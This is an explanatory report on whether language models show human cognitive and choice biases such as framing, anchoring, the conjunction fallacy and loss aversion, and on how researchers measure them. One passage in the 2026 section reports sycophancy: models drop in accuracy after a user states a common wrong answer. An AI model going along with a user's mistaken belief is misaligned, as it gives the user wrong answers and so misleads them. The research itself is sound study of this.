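# Human cognitive and moral biases reproduced by language models

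## What a cognitive bias is and how it is measured in a language model

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgment or choice from a stated standard, such as logic, probability theory or consistency across equivalent questions. Psychologists have described well over a hundred of them in people. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from large amounts of human writing. When researchers give them psychology experiments designed for people, the models often err in the same direction as people. For example, an irrelevant number pulls their estimates up or down, and their choices can change when the same outcomes are described in different words. The models also make errors that people do not make.

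Whether language models reproduce human biases matters in practice because companies and public bodies already use models to help with decisions. It also bears on an argument that if training on human text passes on human biases, perhaps it passes on human values too, and the biases are a visible sign of this. Judging that argument requires care about what an experiment on a model measures.

### How psychologists detect a bias

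Researchers usually test for a cognitive bias by writing two versions of a question that should get the same answer, giving each version to a different group of people, and comparing the groups' answers. In the best-known example, *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked 152 students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people and to choose between two programs against it. One program would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The certain option was chosen by 72% of the students. Another 155 students read the same problem with the outcomes stated as deaths. Under one program, 400 people would die for certain. Under the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of these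 students chose the certain option.

Either the sure thing or the gamble can be a reasonable choice, depending on a person's attitude to risk. But no stable attitude to risk explains a swing of fifty percentage points between two descriptions of the same outcomes. This swing is a framing effect. Separate groups are needed because someone who sees both versions may answer consistently only because they notice that the versions match.

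A bias can also appear as two groups giving the same answer when the standard requires different ones. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which people read short personality sketches and judged how likely each was to describe an engineer rather than a lawyer. One group was told that the sketches came from a pool of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other that the pool held 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Under Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the odds that a sketch describes an engineer equal the odds in the pool multiplied by a factor for how much better the sketch fits engineers than lawyers. That factor is the same for both groups, so the first group's odds should be (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.4, times the second group's. The two groups gave essentially the same probabilities, and both said 50% for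 a sketch written to carry no information.

Tversky and Kahneman began the collaboration behind these experiments in 1969, when Kahneman invited Tversky to speak in a seminar on applied psychology (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983). They explained the errors by proposing that people rely on heuristics, simple rules that replace a hard judgment with an easier one. For example, people judge whether someone is an engineer by how much that person resembles a typical engineer, judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and estimate a quantity by adjusting from a number at hand. This last habit leads to anchoring, in which an estimate stays too close to the starting number.

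Tversky and Kahneman called such rules "quite useful" and compared them to judging distance by sharpness. Near objects usually look sharper, so the rule usually works, but in poor visibility it makes everything seem too far away. Much of the later research focused on the errors. Defenders of the shortcuts reply that time and attention are limited, so a rule that takes little effort and is nearly right may be the best one available. Lieder, Griffiths and Huys argued this for anchoring in a 2018 article, describing the bias in the title as a rational use of cognitive resources. Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, offer a similar explanation for models as one possibility. In their tests, an irrelevant number moved a model's answer less when the model was more confident in its answer beforehand, even if that answer was wrong. People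 also anchor more when they are unsure.

This report defines a bias as a departure from a standard, which leaves open whether the bias is a flaw, since a departure can still be a worthwhile trade-off. Explanations of human biases may not apply to models. A shortcut that saves a person effort may not save a model any, and a model that gives the same answer as a person may do so for a different reason.

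### The stages of training

Developers build most chatbots in stages, and a bias could enter at any of them. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of mostly human writing. The resulting pretrained model is good at continuing a document but unreliable at answering a request. Instruction tuning trains it further on examples of requests and good answers. Preference tuning then pushes it toward answers that people, or models used in their place, rate highly. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known form of preference tuning.

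The pretraining text contains many biased human judgments, as well as textbooks and articles that describe such judgments. People write many of the examples for instruction tuning, and raters may reward an answer because it matches their own intuition.

### Carrying the experiment over to a model

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software draws one, so the same question can get different answers. Before the draw, the software adjusts the probabilities using a setting called temperature. It raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 70% and option B 30%. At temperature 1, these probabilities stay the same. At 0.5, the software squares and rescales them, which raises A's probability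 to about 84%. At 0, it always picks the more likely option.

Researchers ask the same question many times. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked each model each of sixteen questions 100 times at temperature 0.5, and treated each call as one participant. A new call carries no memory of earlier ones. In many of the human experiments they copied, the same person answered both versions of a question, so they often put both versions in a single prompt and told the model to treat the scenarios as separate. This let them classify the answers as a pair, but it also let the model see the comparison.

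In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2025), Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues tested each bias with pairs of prompts. Each pair has a neutral control prompt and a treatment prompt that adds the element meant to trigger the bias. The model answers the two prompts in separate calls. The researchers set the temperature to zero and got variety from 200 management scenarios with five variants each, which gave 1,000 pairs of prompts for every bias.

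### The bias score, with an example

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) reprints an anchoring test from this collection. The test gives the model the role of a quality assurance manager at a semiconductor company who must allocate some share of the testing equipment to a new testing protocol. The control prompt has one question, what share to allocate, with options from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The treatment prompt puts another question first, "Do you intend to allocate more than 74% for this purpose?", and then repeats the control question with the same options.

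The bias score turns the two answers into a number between −1 and 1. In the form that Malberg and colleagues use most often, it is

bias score = k × (control answer − treatment answer) ÷ (the larger of the two),

where k is either 1 or −1, so that a positive score always means a shift in the direction the bias predicts. A high anchor should raise the answer, so here k is −1. Suppose the model allocates 40% in the control and 60% in the treatment. The score is (60 − 40) ÷ 60, or 0.33. Had it chosen 40% both times, the score would be zero. Had the anchor pushed it down from 60% to 40%, the score would be −0.33.

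Because of the division, a ten-point shift scores 0.5 when it goes from 10% to 20% but only 0.11 when it goes from 80% to 90%. Malberg and colleagues also define a more general form, which compares how far each answer lies from a chosen reference point. If that point is 70%, the option nearest the anchor, the control answer of 40% is 30 points away and the treatment answer of 60% is 10 points away. The score is then (30 − 10) ÷ 30, or 0.67, double what the same answers scored under the first formula. It is therefore safer to compare models on one test than to conclude that a model is "more biased" on anchoring than on another bias.

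Across twenty models from 2024, the anchoring score averaged 0.39 and ranged from −0.05 to 0.67, while a simulated respondent that picked options at random scored zero. The anchor usually affected the answer, but the reason is less clear. Someone who hears the question about 74% could reasonably take it as a hint that figures of that size are normal, and following a hint is not an error. The classic experiment avoids giving such a hint by taking its number from a wheel. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) adapts this experiment for models, with a roulette wheel that lands on 10 or 65 before a question about the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Owusu and Feldman similarly had a slot machine stop on 64 or 79 before asking how old Gandhi was when he died.

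These last two studies also didn't use repeated runs. Valencia-Clavijo recorded the probability a model assigned to each answer from 0% to 100% and calculated the average answer from them. Owusu and Feldman listed nine possible answers and measured how much probability shifted between them once the slot machine appeared. This approach removes random variation from sampling, but it limits the model to a fixed list of answers. It may also miss the effect of letting a model write out its reasoning before it answers, as Malberg and colleagues did.

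### Rational, humanlike or neither

A bias score gives the size and direction of a shift but does not directly compare the model with people. To make that comparison, Bini and colleagues sort the model's answers into three classes. An answer is rational if it matches what an agent with rational preferences and beliefs would say, humanlike if it is irrational but matches the most common answer among human participants, and "other" if it is neither.

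One of their questions, for example, was published by Kahneman and Tversky in 1979 and has two versions. In the first, you have received $1,000 and must choose between a sure $500 more and a 50% chance of $1,000 more. In the second, you have received $2,000 and must choose between a sure loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. In both versions, the sure option leaves you with $1,500, and the gamble leaves you with $1,000 or $2,000 at even odds. Most people take the sure gain in the first version and gamble in the second. A model that does the same is classed as humanlike, a model that takes the sure option twice is classed as rational, and any other response is classed as "other".

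The scheme is useful because it separates irrational choices that match those of most people from irrational choices that don't. A model that gambles for the gain and then accepts the sure loss is inconsistent, but most people do the reverse, so it is unlikely to have inherited the pattern from them. However, the "other" class also includes models that gamble both times, which is consistent. Expected utility theory, the standard that Bini and colleagues apply, allows an agent to like risk, so their "rational" class here also assumes caution. "Humanlike" refers only to the majority's choices. In the disease problem, 28% of the students who read about lives saved chose the gamble.

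### Why one prompt is weak evidence, and a run is not a person

A test that uses only one wording can't separate the bias from the other effects of that wording. Models can favor an option because of its place in the list, so Malberg and colleagues reversed the order of the options in a random half of their tests. A model has probably also seen a famous wording in training, along with the published results, so Valencia-Clavijo left the question about African countries out of the overall score. The replacement questions asked about other groups of countries, and some used new pairs of anchors, from 15 and 70 up to 35 and 90, always 55 points apart. Even then, how much the anchor contributed to a model's answer varied with the design of the prompt.

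Bias scores can also differ between models trained in the same way, because training is partly random. Itzhak and colleagues tuned one pretrained model, T5, three times on the same instruction data and changed only the random seed, which affects such things as the order of the examples. The anchoring scores were 0.28, 0.29 and −0.01, so anyone who tested only the third version would have reported that the model does not anchor.

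When a model chooses the sure option in 72% of runs, the figure describes one system's probabilities for one prompt, whereas the same figure from a group of students describes differences among people with separate histories. The experimenter can change the model's percentage by lowering the temperature. More runs make the estimate of that percentage more precise but add no new subjects, so a tiny p-value from thousands of runs is little evidence about other wordings, let alone other models. Researchers have to vary the prompts and the models to support broader conclusions.

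### Two hypotheses about what a bias reveals

Suppose a model passes all these checks and still shows a human bias. Two explanations compete.

Value transmission is the hypothesis that pretraining gives a model humanlike values that guide its choices, as well as knowledge of what people value. If it is right, a bias that reflects a value, such as a special reluctance to cause harm, should appear even in situations unlike any published experiment. The bias should also persist when the wording or answer format changes, be consistent with the model's other choices, and appear when the model carries out tasks as well as when it answers questionnaires.

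Surface copying is the hypothesis that a model reproduces patterns in how people write or are described, without sharing the processes or values behind them. If this is right, the bias should be strongest when the prompt resembles familiar text, and should fade or reverse when a researcher disguises the problem. It should also change easily when the prompt tells the model to adopt a different identity, or persona.

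Both hypotheses predict a humanlike answer to the disease problem as Tversky and Kahneman wrote it, so that answer can't be used to tell which hypothesis is right. The probabilities a model assigns to possible answers don't settle the question either. Valencia-Clavijo takes shifts in those probabilities as a sign of something deeper than surface imitation, but a model that had only learned how people's estimates follow an anchor would show the same shifts. The right explanation may also differ from one bias to another. A model could have copied anchoring from the way people write about numbers and still have absorbed a real aversion to causing harm.

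## Errors in logic and probability

Logic and probability theory determine the correct answer to some questions, so a reply can be judged wrong without first deciding how much risk is reasonable. Psychologists have collected many such questions that most people get wrong. Language models in 2022 often made the same mistakes. By 2026 the best models answered the famous questions correctly but still failed some new versions of them.

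### Four questions that people get wrong

The conjunction fallacy is judging two things to be more probable together than one of them is alone. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reprints an example that Tversky and Kahneman made famous. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and, as a student, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Is it more probable that she is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement? Most people choose the second description, but it can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman attributed the error to Linda's resemblance to a typical feminist, while some later psychologists attribute it to random noise in people's estimates.

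Base-rate neglect, the error people made with the engineers and lawyers, means giving too little weight to how common something is. In the cab problem, 85% of a city's cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness to an accident, who identifies colors correctly 80% of the time, says the cab was blue. Many people put the chance that it was blue at 80%. But out of 100 cabs, the witness would call 12 of the 15 blue ones and 17 of the 85 green ones blue. Only 12 of those 29 cabs are blue, so the correct answer is about 41%.

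The cognitive reflection test consists of short questions that each have an attractive wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The intuitive answer is ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is five cents.

A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion. It is valid if the conclusion has to be true whenever the premises are, even if the premises are false in fact. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, give these two examples:

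- All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore whales walk.
- All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers.

The argument about whales is valid even though its conclusion is false. The argument about roses has a true conclusion but is invalid, because its premises would also hold if roses were animals. People tend to get both wrong because they judge an argument's validity partly by whether its conclusion is believable. This is called a content effect, or belief bias.

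### GPT-3 and the altered vignettes

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) gave 12 short problems from the psychology literature to the largest version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. It answered six correctly and made the usual human mistake on the other six. It chose the feminist bank teller and gave the intuitive wrong answer to all three cognitive reflection questions. It also judged a small hospital and a large one equally likely to have days when more than 60% of the babies born are boys, although the small one has more of them because small samples vary more. On the cab problem, its answer was nearly right and better than most people's.

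The 12 problems included the Wason selection task. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on the other side. Only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule, so the answer is A and 7. Most people pick A and 4, but GPT-3 picked A and 7.

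Binz and Schulz then made small changes to the problems. When they listed the cards as 4, 7, A and K, GPT-3 picked A and K. When they said that all the city's cabs were blue or green and asked for the probability that the cab in the accident was black, it answered 20%. When they changed the bat-and-ball question so that the bat cost a dollar more than itself, it still priced the ball at ten cents.

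These replies weaken the case that GPT-3 reasoned as people do, even on the questions where its answers matched theirs. A person who ignores base rates would still know that a cab can't be black if the city has no black cabs. Binz and Schulz point out that GPT-3's training data probably included the famous problems or similar ones.

### Believable conclusions

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) wrote new problems for *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* to avoid familiar wording, and gave them to both people and models. The updated paper covers five models, including Google's PaLM 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Both people and models judged syllogisms more accurately when the believability of the conclusion matched the validity of the argument. Their main error was accepting invalid arguments because the conclusions were believable. In a 1983 experiment cited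 in the paper, people accepted such arguments 90% of the time.

On the card task, some rules were arbitrary and others described familiar situations. For example, if the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16, it is fairly easy to see that the beer and 16 cards need checking. Lampinen and colleagues required everyone to pick exactly two cards. Overall, people did no better than chance. The slowest 15%, who spent more than 80 seconds on a problem, beat chance on the realistic rules but not on the arbitrary ones. The models were generally more accurate than people and also did better on realistic rules, although the advantage was only marginally significant for two of the five models. In earlier research, mathematics students and academic mathematicians solved fewer than half of the arbitrary versions, so the human participants here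 were not unusually weak.

Models also resembled people on individual problems. They tended to fail on the syllogisms that people often got wrong, and they were less confident where people took longer to answer. On the card task, however, their mistakes differed. People tended to pick the two cards that the rule mentions. Models did this less, and more often picked a card that the rule doesn't apply to, such as the soda.

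Lampinen and colleagues suggest two ways a model could acquire a content effect. It could copy bad inferences that people have written down. Or it could learn what is generally true, because that helps it predict text that is mostly true, and then use this knowledge when a question calls for logic alone. In the second case, the model would make a humanlike error without having copied it from anyone.

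### Intuitive errors that grew and then vanished

In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) tested ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4, and 455 people on 150 new questions in the style of the cognitive reflection test. They sorted the replies into correct answers, the intuitive errors that the questions were designed to trigger, and all other replies.

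The smallest models rarely made the intuitive error, because they hardly understood the questions. GPT-1 answered one of them with "a lot". Intuitive errors made up less than 5% of replies in models up to the second-smallest version of GPT-3. They rose to 21% in the next version and to between 70% and 90% in the largest ones, well above the human rate. The rate then fell with ChatGPT.

| | Correct | Intuitive error | Other |
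|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |

One test used 50 questions that contain a hidden false assumption, such as how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, when it was Noah who took them. GPT-3 overlooked the false assumption 72% of the time and caught it 18% of the time. ChatGPT-4 caught it 88% of the time.

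The ChatGPT models usually wrote out their reasoning before answering, which explains part of the change. When Hagendorff and colleagues told GPT-3 to use algebra, its intuitive errors on the reflection questions fell from 80% to 29%, but correct answers rose only from 5% to 28% because much of its algebra was wrong. ChatGPT-4 still got 88% right when told to give the shortest possible answer without explanation, so most of its improvement did not depend on written reasoning.

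Size is also an unlikely explanation, because ChatGPT-3.5 was probably about as large as the GPT-3 version it came from. The researchers suggest that the difference came from more human feedback in training and exposure to many questions of this type. They showed that exposure can work quickly. GPT-3's accuracy on questions like the bat and ball rose from 0% to 78% with 30 solved examples in the prompt.

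In *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024) report that most of the models' wrong answers to a set of classic reasoning tasks did not match the usual human mistake. GPT-3.5 made humanlike errors most often, in 21.7% of its replies. Each question had one obvious trap, which may have made humanlike errors look more common than they were.

### What remained in 2026

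In *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) repeated classic tests on the latest commercial models and no longer saw the errors that earlier studies had reported. They then tested models from eight companies, including ChatGPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1, on less familiar material. They used 20 probability problems on which intuition misleads, rewording the known ones to hide their origin, and 50 ordinary exercises from a university textbook. They ran each model with and without a mode that reasons at length before answering.

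Models averaged 0.96 accuracy on the textbook exercises and 0.59 on the counterintuitive ones. ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning on had the best score on the counterintuitive exercises, at 0.84. Reasoning helped far more on these than on the ordinary problems. In a separate comparison, models were nearly perfect on most famous paradoxes in their usual wording, but their scores fell by over 20% on average when the researchers disguised the same problems. The true effect of losing the familiar wording may be larger, because some of the stronger models recognized the original problems through the disguise.

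A disguised version of the Monty Hall problem shows why a model's wrong answer need not be the mistake people make. In the original problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a sheep (traditionally a goat) and offers a swap. Swapping doubles the chance of winning from one third to two thirds, but most people think it makes no difference. In the version by Avena and colleagues, the contestant instead wants one particular sheep, which the host can't tell from the other. The host chooses at random among the unpicked doors that hide a sheep, and opens one to reveal the sheep the contestant doesn't want.

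The host can reveal the ordinary sheep in two cases. If the contestant first picked the special sheep, which has a probability of 1/3, the host had to reveal the ordinary one. If the contestant picked the car, also 1/3, the host revealed the ordinary sheep only half the time, which gives 1/6. The contestant therefore has the special sheep with probability (1/3) ÷ (1/3 + 1/6), or two thirds, and should keep the door. Several models advised switching, which is the right answer to the standard Monty Hall problem but not the one most people give by intuition. These models seem to have learned the textbook correction to that intuition and applied it to a problem where it gives the wrong answer.

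An accuracy score can't separate such mistakes from humanlike ones, so 0.59 doesn't measure how much human bias was left. It doesn't measure mathematical ability either, because the problems needed only elementary probability, and Avena and colleagues note that AI was by then contributing to research mathematics.

The researchers also measured sycophancy, the tendency to go along with what a user appears to believe. After each problem, they added a "my take" from the user with a wrong answer. When the user gave only a wrong number, chosen to match the usual human error, accuracy fell by 11% relative to the earlier test. It fell by 7% when the user also gave a flawed argument written by the researchers, and by 34% when the argument came from a model that had really made the mistake. Every model lost some accuracy, and the reasoning mode gave no clear protection. A user who expresses a common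 misconception can therefore cause errors that the model would otherwise avoid.

The best models also showed little of the human tendency to judge a syllogism by whether its conclusion is believable. Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms and compared accuracy when believability pointed to the right answer with accuracy when it pointed to the wrong one. The gap was under two percentage points in the four most accurate models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. It reached 47 points in a small Llama model, but that figure is hard to interpret. Most of the unbelievable conclusions in the set were nonsense sentences. The small Llama model also called most arguments invalid, and given the mix of items, a model that always answered "invalid" would show a gap of about 52 points without considering the content.

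Some human errors in reasoning about causes did not carry over to most models. Suppose that either a burglar or an earthquake can set off an alarm. If the alarm rings and you learn that there was a burglar, an earthquake becomes less likely, but people don't lower their estimate enough. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) found that most models adjust properly. Results also vary by task within a single model. In *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* (2026), ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini beat a human control group on the card task in English, Hebrew and Russian, except for ChatGPT in Russian. The same models still made human-like errors when judging how common different sorts of words are.

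### The conjunction fallacy in new wording

Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe, returns a choice with probabilities and writes no text, so it is useful for seeing what a recent model does without written reasoning. In *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave Jev 150 cognitive reflection questions, and it answered 99% correctly. It also answered 96% correctly on control versions in which the intuitive answer is right, so it had not simply learned to avoid the intuitive answer. The task was easier than Hagendorff and colleagues' because Jev could check each listed answer against the question.

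Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, found a very different result for conjunctions. Jev answered the original problem correctly all 500 times. They then wrote a new version, which also asked whether a person is more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and belong to an activist group. Jev answered it wrongly all 500 times, with an average confidence of about 95%.

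To check whether this result was specific to one text, the researchers wrote 30 more scenarios, and 54% of Jev's 15,000 answers were wrong. Jev was always right on eleven scenarios and always wrong on nine. In two others, it went from always wrong to always right when the order of the options was reversed. Jev may be unusual, and models that reason before answering might do better, but Jev's perfect score on the Linda problem did not predict whether it would apply the same rule elsewhere.

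### Removed or overridden

If better reasoning removes a bias, the bias looks like a limit of ability. A disposition that a model absorbed from people should remain when its arithmetic improves, just as a person can take a statistics course without caring any less about their family. On this view, the errors that faded between GPT-3 and the models of 2026 were not evidence of inherited values.

One reply is that reasoning may override the intuitive answer without removing it, as it can in people. Many people who solve the bat-and-ball problem first think of the wrong answer, ten cents. In Lampinen and colleagues' study, participants who answered slowly did better than those who answered quickly, but no one concluded from this that human belief bias isn't real.

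The best evidence for this reply comes from models' activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes text. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) recorded the activations of ten open models in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*. They averaged the activations for arguments that a model labeled valid, subtracted the average for those it labeled invalid, and treated the difference as the model's direction for validity. They found a direction for plausibility in the same way, using statements that the model labeled true or false.

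In the two models described most fully, the directions for validity and plausibility had a cosine similarity between 0.48 and 0.64, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The validity direction had little similarity to the directions for two unrelated concepts. The overlap between validity and plausibility also affected behavior, since pushing a model's activations along the plausibility direction could flip its verdict on validity.

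Asking for step-by-step reasoning greatly reduced the content effect, which Bertolazzi and colleagues score from −1 to 1, with zero meaning that plausibility makes no difference. The score fell from 0.35 to 0.10 in one model and from 0.21 to 0.01 in the other. Across all the models, however, the overlap between the directions representing validity and plausibility did not differ significantly with and without reasoning. The models mostly stopped making the error but still represented validity and plausibility similarly, which is consistent with reasoning overriding the bias. The test may have missed a real difference, though, and the researchers measured the overlap only just before the answer.

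Writing out its reasoning doesn't always stop a model from choosing a believable answer over a logically correct one. In tests described in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), models told to reason step by step and ignore plausibility still often produced logical-looking steps that justified the believable answer.

The override account fits cognitive reflection questions less well. ChatGPT-4 rarely needed written reasoning to avoid the intuitive wrong answer, and Jev's average probability for that answer was at most 9% on each of the nine questions that Imperatrice and colleagues used. Training seems to have replaced the first answer itself. On a sunk cost problem, Jev's probabilities show a bias that its choices don't. In all 2,000 trials, it declined to put more money into a failing project, but in the original version of the problem,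 mentioning money already spent raised its probability of investing from 1% to about 6% or 7%.

An intuition that persists in a model may not reflect a value. Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that models link validity with plausibility because most valid arguments in their training text also have true premises. That would be a learned expectation about arguments, which doesn't require wanting anything. Questions about preferences are a better place to look for inherited values, because skill at logic doesn't determine what to prefer. Bini and colleagues found that larger and newer models were more rational on questions about beliefs but more humanlike on questions about preferences.

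## Framing, loss aversion and other biases in choice

Errors of preference only show up across several choices, because a set of choices can contradict itself even when each one is reasonable.

### Why the two lotteries contradict each other

In the gain version of Kahneman and Tversky's pair of lotteries, people first receive $1,000, and most then take a sure $500 over a gamble. In the loss version, they first receive $2,000, and most then gamble rather than accept a sure loss of $500. The possible final amounts are the same in both versions.

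Expected utility theory assigns a utility, u, to each level of total wealth and ranks options by their average utility. If a person starts with wealth W, the sure option in both versions is worth u(W + 1,500) and the gamble is worth ½u(W + 1,000) + ½u(W + 2,000). A person who takes the sure gain in one version but gambles on the loss in the other is ranking the same two options in opposite orders, which no function u allows, however much or little the person likes risk.

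Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory assigns value to gains and losses relative to a reference point, with each further dollar mattering less than the one before. If value grows with the square root of the amount, a sure gain of $500 is worth 22.4 and an even chance of gaining $1,000 is worth 15.8, so a person would choose the sure gain. For losses of the same size, the values are −22.4 and −15.8, so the person would choose the gamble.

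The theory accounts for loss aversion separately, by multiplying the value of every loss by a number λ. If λ is 2, and the square root is left out for simplicity, an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100 has a value of 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 2 × 100 = −25. A person with this λ refuses the bet, although it pays $25 on average. λ doesn't affect the choices in the lottery pair, because the loss version offers only losses and λ scales them all equally. A model can therefore reverse its choice between the two versions, as people do, without being loss averse.

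Some would argue that the reversal is not irrational. If losing money you already hold hurts, you have a reason to treat the two versions differently, and the theory leaves this out because it focuses on total wealth. This defense is harder to make for a model, which neither receives nor loses money.

### Preferences and beliefs moved in opposite directions

Bini and colleagues gave this pair and 15 other questions to twelve models, three each from OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama families. The three were a large model that was new at the time, a smaller one of the same generation and an older one. The table gives the share of humanlike answers from the four large models to the six questions about preferences.

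| Bias | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal on the lottery pair | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Loss aversion | 0% | 66% | 88% | 0% |
| Giving small probabilities too much weight | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Judging one choice in isolation from others | 81% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Preferring known odds to unknown ones | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Extra impatience when a reward is immediate | 0% | 100% | 100% | 93% |

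Most of the remaining answers were rational. The main exception was the question about small probabilities, where Claude, Gemini and Llama mostly gave answers that were neither rational nor humanlike.

Choices became more humanlike as models advanced. Claude 2 gave mostly humanlike answers to one of the six preference questions, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three and Claude 3 Opus to four. Answers to the ten questions about beliefs, such as base rates and anchoring, became more rational instead. Gemini 1.0 Pro got two right, the small Gemini 1.5 Flash five and Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten. Across the families, the newer large models gave humanlike answers about preferences 27 percentage points more often than the older ones, and rational answers about beliefs 41 points more often. Size had similar effects, although the rise in humanlike preferences with size was not statistically significant. With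 only six preference questions, one or two unusual ones could shift the result.

Bini and colleagues looked for the same split in two tasks closer to financial work, using the six models that accept images. In the forecasting task, a model is given a chart of 40 past values and predicts the next ones. Each value is a fixed fraction ρ of the previous one plus random noise, so the best forecast of the next value is ρ times the latest. If the latest value is 50 and ρ is 0.2, the best forecast is 10. People forecast as if ρ were higher, expecting too much of a recent high to last. The smaller models did too, but the larger ones forecast with something close to the true ρ. The larger models made the same error as people, though, when they predicted five steps ahead and when the prompt told them what kind of equation had produced the data. People's forecasts don't change when they are given that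 information.

In the investment task, models saw price charts for 1,000 stocks and decided how much of 1,000 units of money to invest in each. People invest more when the most eye-catching days on a chart were good ones. On Bini and colleagues' main measure, only Claude 3 Opus clearly did the same. The small GPT and Gemini models invested less in such stocks, and the large ones did too, but to a lesser degree. Bini and colleagues report that larger models depended more strongly on whether those days were good, and they count this as a humanlike preference, but their coefficients suggest a weaker conclusion.

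Bini and colleagues conjecture that preference tuning partly causes the humanlike choices, because it fits a model to what people like. They suggest that beliefs improved because more data and computing power help a model find statistical truths. They tested neither idea, and all twelve models had gone through RLHF, so comparing them can't isolate its effect.

### How common the biases are

Malberg and colleagues tested 20 language models for 30 biases and found each bias in at least some of the models. The framing effect was one of the strongest, with an average bias score of 0.41 and a positive score in every model. Loss aversion averaged 0.33. They found no clear link between a model's general ability and the overall strength of its biases.

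On two biases, the models leaned strongly in the opposite direction from people. People tend to stick with the current arrangement (status quo bias) and to sell investments that have gained value while keeping those that have lost it (the disposition effect). The models averaged −0.42 on the first and −0.69 on the second, so they favored change in both cases. It is hard to see how a model would learn this from human habits alone. Advice to investors often warns against holding on to losing investments, so the models may have learned the advice rather than the behavior.

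The two studies' results also differ for particular models. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the loss-averse answer in 88 of 100 runs of Bini and colleagues' question, but its loss aversion score across Malberg and colleagues' more varied scenarios was 0.01.

*The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on eight biases, using 220 scenario templates developed with psychologists. The average share of biased answers ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Larger models generally gave fewer biased answers, though the improvement shrank beyond about 32 billion parameters.

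This seems to contradict Bini and colleagues' finding that choices become more humanlike with size, but the two teams score choices differently. One of Knipper and colleagues' examples offers a sure 100 coins or a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. They count taking the sure coins as biased because the gamble pays 150 on average, but a cautious person could consistently prefer the sure coins. A model that picks the option with the higher average looks unbiased on questions like this, and larger models are better at calculating that average.

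### Telling a model to be rational

Instructing a model to be rational reduces its biases only slightly, which suggests that they may be more than a default style of answering. Bini and colleagues added one sentence telling the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility. Rational answers rose by 4.3 percentage points on preferences and 3.3 on beliefs, though the second increase was only marginally significant. Telling the model to think of itself as an ordinary retail investor lowered rational answers on preferences by 3.9 points. The models also labeled their own reasoning as intuitive or analytical. The rational-investor sentence made the "analytical" label 11 points more common, but such labels are weak evidence of how a model reached its answer.

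Longer instructions did not help. On the three questions drawn from prospect theory, adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility did not significantly change the answers. In another test, Bini and colleagues added a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings and told the model to avoid the mistakes it described. Rational answers fell by 29 points and humanlike answers rose by 20. They suggest that too much information hinders the models. But the four-step procedure was also long and did no clear harm, so the description of human behavior may itself have prompted the models to reproduce it.

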